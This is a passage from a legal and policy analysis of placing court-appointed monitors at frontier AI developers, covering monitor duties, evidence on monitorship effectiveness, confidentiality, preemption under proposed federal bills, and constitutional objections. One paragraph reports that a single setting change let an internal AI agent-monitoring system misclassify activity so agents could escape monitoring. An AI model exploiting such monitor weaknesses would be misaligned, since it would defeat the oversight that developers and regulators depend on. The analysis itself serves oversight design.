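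A larger coalition would have drawbacks for anyone concerned about catastrophic risk. The company would want every state to give up all its claims over the launch, and states concerned mostly about children might agree in return for stronger parental controls. A provision like one in the Meta judgment could prevent this. According to PPC Land, that provision preserves claims arising from state investigations that Colorado's attorney general had identified in a letter the day before. California could reserve its claims over model testing in the same way while joining a settlement about teenagers.

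The states could follow the Meta model and have the monitor report to a committee, to keep dangerous test results out of dozens of state offices. For weapons-related tests, the committee might receive only the monitor's conclusions.

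## What a monitor would do at an AI developer, and how well monitors work

No publicly known monitor has checked how a frontier developer tests its models for catastrophic risk. The best guides to the job are monitorships in other industries and the work of the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI let into their offices in 2026. *Independent Corporate Compliance Monitors as Vehicles for Restoring Social License*, a *Texas Law Review* article, lists a monitor's three usual duties: evaluating a company's internal controls and compliance programme, recommending improvements, and reporting periodically to the company and the government.

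### The job in the skipped-test example

At the hypothetical company, the monitor would first reconstruct the launch of 1 March 2028 and then check each later launch in the same way. Much of the work would be comparing records.

| Record | What the monitor would look for |
|---|---|
| The framework, including old versions | Every test and review the company promised, and any promise it dropped shortly before a launch |
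| Test logs | The date and result of each test, and the version of the model that staff tested |
| Launch approvals and committee minutes | Who approved the release, and whether they had seen the results |
| The transparency report | Whether the published list of tests matches the logs |
| Incident logs | Problems after launch that a skipped test might have caught |

The version matters because a developer may keep training a model after testing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to verify that the model they examine is the one the company deploys.

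The monitor would interview the testers who should have run the biological weapons test, the managers who set the launch date, the members of the safety committee and the engineers who released the model. The minutes would show that the committee never met, but staff would have to explain whether someone forgot to call the meeting or a manager cancelled it.

Employees might not be frank with a monitor. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, want to protect their pay or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. The paper suggests private interviews, anonymous reporting and a clear explanation of what the agreement covers. A court could also forbid the developer from punishing anyone who talks to the monitor.

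The monitor would need more than documents and interviews. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, which could then escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The hypothetical company's release software might similarly have an override missing from its policy documents, so the monitor would need to inspect the software and the original test logs. The monitor would not need the model's weights or the company's training methods.

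The monitor would report to the judge, attorney general or agency behind the order. Quarterly reports are common, but a report on the first three months of 2028 would have arrived in April at the earliest, at least a month after the model went on sale. The order should therefore also require the company to tell the monitor about each planned launch, perhaps ten days ahead, to leave time for the kind of warning in the illustrative consent order. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, but let a new release or a serious incident trigger its own review.

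The monitorship could sensibly end after two consecutive launches with every promised test and review complete, within a time limit like the one in the illustrative order. The court could extend the term if managers obstructed the monitor or skipped another test.

### Following a procedure and building a safe model

Homewood and colleagues separate compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. Courts can enforce compliance much more easily than adequacy, because judges normally punish contempt only when the order was clear enough for the company to know what it had to do. An order not to release a new frontier model until staff have run every test listed in the framework, and the safety committee has recorded a decision on the results,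 is clear enough. An order not to release an unsafe model is probably too vague, because there is no agreed measure of safety, which was also a problem in the dispute over Illinois's audits.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of confidence for AI audits. At the second level, auditors work for months and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They could conclude, for example, that "the release gate was followed for this deployment". A monitor would have to determine nearly the same thing about the skipped test.

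A company could comply with such an order by running a poor test. If testers had only one afternoon to get weapons advice out of a model, a reassuring result would mean little. A judge could address part of this problem by requiring staff to test the version about to go on sale, with its safeguards removed, for a minimum number of days, using a method that an outside biologist has approved. A monitor can check whether the company met each of these requirements. The company would still decide whether the result shows that the model is safe to sell.

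Vague promises make SB 53's penalties harder to collect, and they are also harder to monitor. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning a framework into a list of specific controls and checking each one. A settlement could include the list, so the company could not remove a test just by editing its framework.

A monitor might conclude that the company had run every test properly and was still about to release something dangerous. The order could let the monitor warn the attorney general, but the warning would not prove a violation. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue for a supervisor with authority to stop a system, saying that outsiders at most AI laboratories can only ask, warn or publish. A court could give a monitor a limited form of that authority by barring each launch until the monitor certifies that the company has run the promised tests. The certificate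 would cover only that fact, so the monitor would not have a general veto over the company's products.

### What research has found about monitors

The main study of whether monitors work is *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023). It examines 193 agreements from 2001 to 2019 in which the US Department of Justice dropped or postponed the prosecution of a publicly listed company in return for reforms. Of these, 59 required a monitor. It compares how the number of legal violations changed at companies with and without a monitor, counting offences ranging from bribery to pollution.

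Companies with monitors committed 18% to 25% fewer violations while the monitor was on site. The average company in the sample had 46 violations over the whole period, and Gallo and colleagues estimate the reduction at 8 to 12 violations. After the monitors left, violations rose to their earlier level.

Prosecutors imposed monitors more often for severe offences and less often on companies that had reported themselves, so Gallo and colleagues also compared companies with similar characteristics and similar agreements. The result held. They also checked whether regulators go easier on a company that has a monitor, but found no drop in environmental inspections during monitorships. Some unmeasured difference between the companies could still explain part of the effect.

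The improvement lasted longer when the monitor had done a similar job before or stayed longer. This finding is less certain because the researchers measured a company's ethical norms by analysing what executives said on calls with investors, and executives can change how they talk without changing how staff behave.

The results may not apply to AI developers. Twenty-seven of the 59 monitors were in bribery cases, and every company in the sample risked criminal prosecution if it broke its agreement. A developer under a state civil order would have less to fear. Gallo and colleagues also caution that private companies may respond differently, and some frontier developers are private.

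Little other research exists. In *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Veronica Root Martinez, a Duke law professor who studies monitors, still described the empirical work as limited. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that these federal agreements do not stop companies from offending again. *Crime and Punishment*, an empirical study, found that, compared with companies that pleaded guilty, companies with such agreements were less likely to commit later crimes but more likely to break regulations. Both works cover settlements in general, so they reveal little about what a monitor adds.

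If the effect fades when the monitor leaves, a court should want changes that last. The hypothetical company could install software that blocks a launch until someone has recorded the result of every promised test. The monitor could confirm that the software works and return a year after the monitorship ends to check whether managers have switched it off.

### Cost

Gallo and colleagues estimate that a monitor's direct costs are about 2% of a company's net income. They also find a lasting fall in innovation, measured by patent filings and the stock market's reaction to new patents. This finding may not apply to AI developers, because they keep many of their methods secret, which makes patents a poor measure of their innovation.

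Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that auditing an AI company at their second level might cost $1 million or more, and that the continuous access needed for their highest two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They call these estimates very uncertain. The cost of a monitor would depend mainly on how much it had to examine, which is a good reason to limit the order to promised tests and launch decisions.

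Monitors do not always stay within such limits. At the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, a monitor appointed under a 2005 agreement about securities fraud uncovered unrelated antitrust violations, and the chief executive lost his job. Shareholders and customers may be glad about the discovery, but it would make other companies wary of agreeing to a monitor. An order can specify in advance what a monitor should do with evidence of an unrelated offence.

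### Depending on the company, and getting too close to it

A monitor gets most of its information from the company under investigation. In July and August 2026, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to Charnock and colleagues, the groups could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

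Brundage and colleagues suggest sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones, and giving employees a protected way to report problems. They also suggest that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. A court-appointed monitor could ask the judge to order access. These measures should expose carelessness and probably a clumsy cover-up, but they might miss a careful one, since even auditors at the second level assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

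Monitors may also grow too friendly with the people they watch, or hope to work for them later. Charnock and colleagues propose rotating evaluators, making them wait before taking a job at the developer, and having off-site colleagues review their findings. Rotation conflicts with the evidence that longer monitorships have more lasting effects. A state could reduce the conflict by keeping the same firm for the whole term and replacing some of its staff partway through.

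The Bristol-Myers Squibb agreement addressed a different kind of pressure by preventing senior managers from pressing for changes to the monitor's drafts. The monitor reported to the Department of Justice every quarter, and senior managers could read each report only after the department had reviewed it. An AI developer would object that it needs to remove dangerous technical details first, but it could ask to do that before anyone publishes the report, without seeing the version that goes to the state.

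### Who gets to read the reports

Most monitors' reports never become public, and companies or officials heavily redact many of those that do. Root's *Greater Transparency in Monitor Reports* sets out the usual arguments. Supporters see publication as an additional check on a company's reforms, while opponents argue that employees speak more frankly when they expect confidentiality. Both could be right, and a report can protect witnesses by leaving out their names and describing what the records show.

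Secrecy also makes it easier for officials to neglect the reports. According to Daily Journal's *The secret life of corporate monitors*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in 2009 that the Department of Justice had lost twelve reports from seven monitors. In two cases the department could not find the agreements themselves. Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023) describes a proposal by Root Martinez to report the outcomes of monitorships publicly, which would at least let outsiders learn whether a company had completed its reforms.

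Outside evaluators at AI developers have won some rights to publish, but the companies keep a good deal of control. OpenAI could redact almost any nonpublic information from the report on the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research, another evaluator, may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

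Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. Under these rules, the monitor in the skipped-test case could publish a list of the promised tests, the date staff ran each one and whether the committee met, without revealing how the biological test works or what the model answered.

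Developers also worry that people suing them could try to get a monitor's full report through the courts. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The order creating the monitorship can restrict who sees the report, but another court might not respect the restriction.

### Trade secrets and model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The figure shows that the risk is real, but it doesn't measure how often outside reviewers cause a breach.

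The usual solution is for the monitor to work where the information is kept. Anthropic has given METR's team company equipment and workspace in its offices. Developers can also log which files a monitor opens and apply the security rules that Illinois allows for auditors. Charnock and colleagues note that lawyers in patent cases already inspect valuable source code on the owner's computers under similar rules. They argue that working on site can be safer than remote access because the developer does not have to send passwords or data over the internet. However, the developer should not have the final say over what the monitor writes down, since it could then remove evidence in the name of security.

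Software might eventually do some of a monitor's reading. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses AI systems that would screen a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and show human inspectors only signs of a violation. Inspectors would have to ensure that the company ran the check every time and that nobody could trick the AI reviewer. For one missing test, having a person read the logs would be simpler and easier for a judge to trust.

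### Finding qualified people

Monitors have usually been lawyers, many of them former prosecutors, even when the misconduct involved engineering or finance. Root Martinez recommends teams that combine legal knowledge with expertise in the industry and in how organizations behave. Homewood and colleagues reached a similar view about AI reviews. They rated the four largest accounting firms high on compliance work but low on AI expertise, and specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research low on compliance work but high on AI expertise. A joint team could cover both.

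The technical half of the team would be hard to find. Anthropic states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, but Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts own shares in such companies. They would bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the audited company, but let other specialists take part if they disclose their holdings. People who recently left a developer could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

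The best-known evaluators already work with the companies they might have to monitor. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, including Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. An evaluator who hopes for wider access next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. A state could still use these evaluators' technical knowledge if it put someone without those ties in charge and had them sign the report.

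Hiring permanent public staff would avoid some of these conflicts, but it would take longer. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and now posts at least two to each. A state would need far fewer people to monitor a handful of AI developers, but it would have to compete with those developers for staff.

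## Federal preemption and constitutional objections

Every way of placing a monitor at an AI developer depends on state law. Congress could block some of these ways, and a federal court could strike down the state acts they rely on. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law displacing the state frontier acts.

### What an executive order can do

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it preempts. Even if it does not, a court can find a state law preempted because nobody could obey both the state and federal laws, or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only if Congress gave it authority over the subject.

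A president cannot void a state law by signing an order. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the US Supreme Court explained that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement preferences of federal officials. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, therefore gave instructions to federal agencies:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, on grounds that include interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations.
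- The Commerce Department was to list burdensome state laws, including any that may compel disclosures in breach of the First Amendment, and to withhold some broadband money from the states concerned.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal deception law preempts state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

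The Federal Communications Commission's standard is the only measure that could displace a frontier act without a lawsuit or a new statute. But Congress gave the commission authority over communications by wire and radio, and training a model is hard to fit within that authority. The Federal Trade Commission's task concerns the output users receive from models, while the frontier acts cover tests, reports and frameworks.

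The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act. It still could, and if enforcement was close enough, it could sue before the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January.

The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House had been sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies. A federal preference for industry self-regulation does not displace state law, because voluntary commitments have no legal force. Developers that want relief from state laws need Congress to act.

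### The proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A fact sheet from Trahan's office (2026) described the targets as laws that "specifically regulate AI model development", such as California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that the draft could also displace the three frontier acts, but would spare state laws of general applicability.

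The sponsors then narrowed the clause and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, referred to two House committees. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the text to follow, so the July wording may change. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

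Senate negotiators were working on their own draft in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft combined a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would preempt the three frontier acts much as the FRONTIER Act would, but also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable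 and Troubling*, he described the draft as a translation of Anthropic's policy ideas into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices.

| | State laws displaced | State laws left alone | What would remain of the power to get a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Laws of general applicability | Deception and nuisance suits |
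| FRONTIER Act (July text) | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | General laws that do not target AI developers, and laws on minors and state procurement | Deception and nuisance suits, though a developer could attack the monitor as an outside audit |
| Anthropic draft (October) | Frontier AI laws, and state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Child safety and some other laws | Possibly a monitor who reports, but probably not one who can stop a launch over catastrophic risk |

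### Would general laws survive?

An attorney general who wants a monitor would rely mainly on general laws, such as California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) or New York's section 63(12). A federal law could preempt SB 53 without preempting those laws. Much would depend on the wording of the preemption clause, as two US Supreme Court cases illustrate.

In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), smokers used Maine's general law against unfair practices to sue over the marketing of "light" cigarettes. Congress had barred states from imposing requirements "based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed because it rested on a duty not to deceive, which applies to every seller. But in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Court stopped attorneys general from using consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements, because Congress had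 used a much broader phrase, preempting state laws "relating to" airline rates.

The FRONTIER Act is closer to the cigarette statute. The text published by Lori Trahan's office (2026) bars states from adopting or enforcing any law, order or other requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. It preserves general laws and orders that "do not target artificial intelligence developers". The UCL, section 63(12) and public nuisance law all fit that description.

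A state could argue that the word "new" spares duties already in force when Congress acts, which would save SB 53. But the clause also forbids states to "enforce" the laws it covers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office makes the sponsors' intention plain by naming SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets. A court would probably treat all three as displaced, at least where they overlap with the federal act. SB 53's whistleblower protections might survive, since the clause covers disclosures and reports by a developer, not by its employees.

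A developer could also argue against the monitor itself. The bill defines outside auditing to include any assessment of a developer's procedures for managing catastrophic risk by someone other than the developer. A monitor who checks whether staff ran a biological weapons test is making such an assessment. The developer would add that a judge's order naming one AI company targets an AI developer, even if the judge issued it under a general law.

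The state has the stronger argument because the bill preserves its authority to "enforce" general laws, and courts enforce them through injunctions. Every injunction names a defendant, so the developer's reading of the exception would preserve a statute but remove its main remedy.

A second, more difficult exception lets states regulate the *use* of AI through consumer protection law, provided they impose no substantive obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". California's suit against OpenAI, which the California Attorney General's Office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), is largely about development and evaluation. OpenAI would argue that this exception governs all consumer protection suits over AI. California would answer that the limit applies only to the exception for use and deployment, not to the one for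 general laws. California's reading seems more natural, but Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that preserves injunctions and monitors under general law.

Even a well-drafted exception might not prevent preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that a clause preserving lawsuits did not protect a lawsuit that conflicted with federal rules on airbags. A developer could similarly argue that a state's monitor interferes with the federal verification system. That argument becomes stronger the more often the state's monitor and the federal verifier give the company incompatible instructions.

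In the skipped-test example, preemption would probably eliminate the penalty suits under the three frontier acts and a UCL claim based on SB 53. The deception claim would survive because it concerns a promise that the company made and broke. The attorney general might also base a UCL claim on the FRONTIER Act's own duty to follow a framework, since *Rose v. Bank of America* allowed a UCL claim based on a federal statute. The company would object that Congress had set out its own procedure for state lawsuits, and that California could not avoid it by suing under the UCL.

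Anthropic's draft, as Hashim describes it, would affect the remedy more. A state judge could perhaps still order the company to run the missing test, but could not suspend the model in the meantime on the ground that it might help someone make a weapon. The state could justify a suspension only by the company's broken promise. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting frontier models.

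### What the FRONTIER Act would give the states

The bill would also let state attorneys general who opt in seek federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Under SB 53, the state could get daily penalties only if it persuaded a judge to count each day as a separate violation.

Attorneys general could also seek injunctions to enforce section 5 of the bill, which covers developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development, measured over three years. Each developer would have to retain a federally licensed "independent verification organization" with access to its unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge both whether the developer had followed its framework and whether its safeguards were adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

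That is closer to a permanent monitor than anything in the state acts, though the developer would hire the verifier. An injunction under section 5 could force a developer to open its records to its verifier. It is less clear that the injunction could force the developer to run a test promised in its framework, because that duty comes from section 4.

The US attorney general would have priority over the states. A state could not sue over violations already at issue in a federal case, and a later federal case would pause the state's. An administration that disliked a state's lawsuit could therefore file its own case and settle cheaply. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

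### One national rule or state action

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors make the usual case for a single national rule. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, Trahan promises developers "a single, clear national standard", and Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, warns of a "fifty-state patchwork". A developer normally trains and tests a model once for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. The harm from a catastrophe would also cross state borders.

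State frontier AI laws do not yet differ much. New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions, and a company can meet both incident reporting deadlines by following the shorter one. The sponsors of federal preemption have a stronger case about the future, because other states could adopt different definitions or require different audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states already disagree on some key definitions and on scope, but also credits them with trying various approaches.

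Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed changes to the FRONTIER Act but objected to its preemption clause and complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The legal research group LawAI wanted a federal law, but with narrower preemption than the June draft and somewhat stronger federal powers. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued in response to Anthropic's draft that if Congress displaces state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules "that can evolve in time". Under that draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, so any later improvement would need another act of Congress.

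Some critics changed their minds after the June draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, now supports the FRONTIER Act because the sponsors limited preemption to the catastrophic-risk issues that the bill itself addresses, according to Lori Trahan's office. Whether a bill preempts state law only on the issues it addresses is a sensible test for any of these proposals. The public would lose little if a stricter federal audit replaced Illinois's. Removing the Illinois audit without a replacement, or relying instead on evaluators who certify themselves, would leave developers less closely watched than they would otherwise be in 2028.

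### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. A developer would argue that the frontier acts force it to publish its views on a disputed subject, catastrophic risk from AI, and then penalize it for not acting consistently with them.

The best precedent for a First Amendment challenge is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to tell the attorney general whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they moderated them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment. The court applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass, because the provisions made companies describe their policies in politically charged categories chosen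 by the state.

California would answer that a framework describes a company's procedures. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their products or services if the rule is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit applied that more lenient test in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* to uphold an Oregon law that made drug companies report information about price increases. An AI developer's report of whether its staff ran a test is as factual as a drug company's report of why a price rose.

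*NetChoice v. Bonta*, another Ninth Circuit ruling from 2024, could help either side. The court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of exposing children to harmful content, because that risk came from speech. It added that a law requiring companies to measure and disclose other kinds of risk might be acceptable. An AI model that escapes its developer's control or attacks a computer network poses a different kind of risk. But a model that explains how to make a biological weapon does so in words, so the company in the skipped-test example could argue that its case is closer to *NetChoice*. California would reply that the act addresses mass casualties and takes no side in a public debate. That reply is persuasive, though no appeals court has considered it.

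The objection is stronger against the Illinois audit than against a framework because the company must publish an outsider's judgment of whether it "substantially complied", which is partly opinion. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), the federal appeals court that covers Illinois struck down a state rule requiring an "18" sticker on video games that met the state's definition of sexually explicit, because the label expressed a subjective judgment. Illinois could respond that the auditor signs the report and that the company can publish a rebuttal. It could also drop the publication requirement and keep the audit.

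A monitor who reports to a judge raises the fewest First Amendment problems, because the company has to open its records and answer questions but does not have to publish a message. If the case is about deception, the First Amendment does not protect the false commercial statement that led to it. A monitor who can stop a launch is easier to challenge, because a developer could argue that releasing a model is speech. The state should therefore let the monitor stop a launch only when a test is missing, never because of what the model might tell its users.

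### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce. A developer could argue that New York therefore may not regulate tests carried out in San Francisco.

The US Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined breeding pigs, and nearly all the pork eaten there came from other states. Farmers in those states complained that California was dictating how they kept their animals. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that have practical effects beyond the state's borders, and the court upheld the dismissal of the case.

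Developers would still have a narrower argument under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), whose test six justices kept. Under that test, a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. A developer would add up the cost of three sets of reports, an audit and possible launch delays. The states would respond that the acts treat local and out-of-state companies alike and place their heavier duties, such as the published framework, only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A $1 million audit would cost the company in the skipped-test example 0.02% of its revenue. A court is unlikely to find that burden clearly excessive compared with the benefit of preventing mass casualties.

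Frameworks are the least vulnerable to constitutional objections because one document can serve all three states. A monitor is more vulnerable because a New York judge would be sending someone into a California laboratory to check tests that affect customers everywhere. The judge could reduce the problem by making the completed test a condition of releasing the model in New York, much as California set a condition for selling pork. Two states could also burden a company unfairly if each installed a monitor to read the same logs, which is another reason for them to agree on a single monitor.

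### Vagueness

A law violates due process if it is so unclear that people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it invites officials to enforce it arbitrarily. Developers could argue that state frontier AI laws are too vague about what makes a catastrophic risk "material" or a statement about it "misleading," and that they set no standard for how detailed a framework must be.

Courts tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate businesses and carry only civil penalties, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). They are stricter when a law may discourage protected speech. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is therefore the part of the frontier acts most open to challenge, although SB 53's good-faith defence helps protect it.

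A company that skipped a biological weapons test it had promised to run would have a weak vagueness objection, because it wrote the promise itself. The objection would be much stronger if the attorney general sought a penalty for a framework that was too general. The vagueness objection has less force against the Illinois audit, because an unfavourable report is not itself an offence.

For a monitor, the wording of the judge's order matters more than that of the statute. Courts have applied the UCL's very broad ban on "unfair" practices for decades. An order limited to the tests and reviews the company promised would largely remove the objection.
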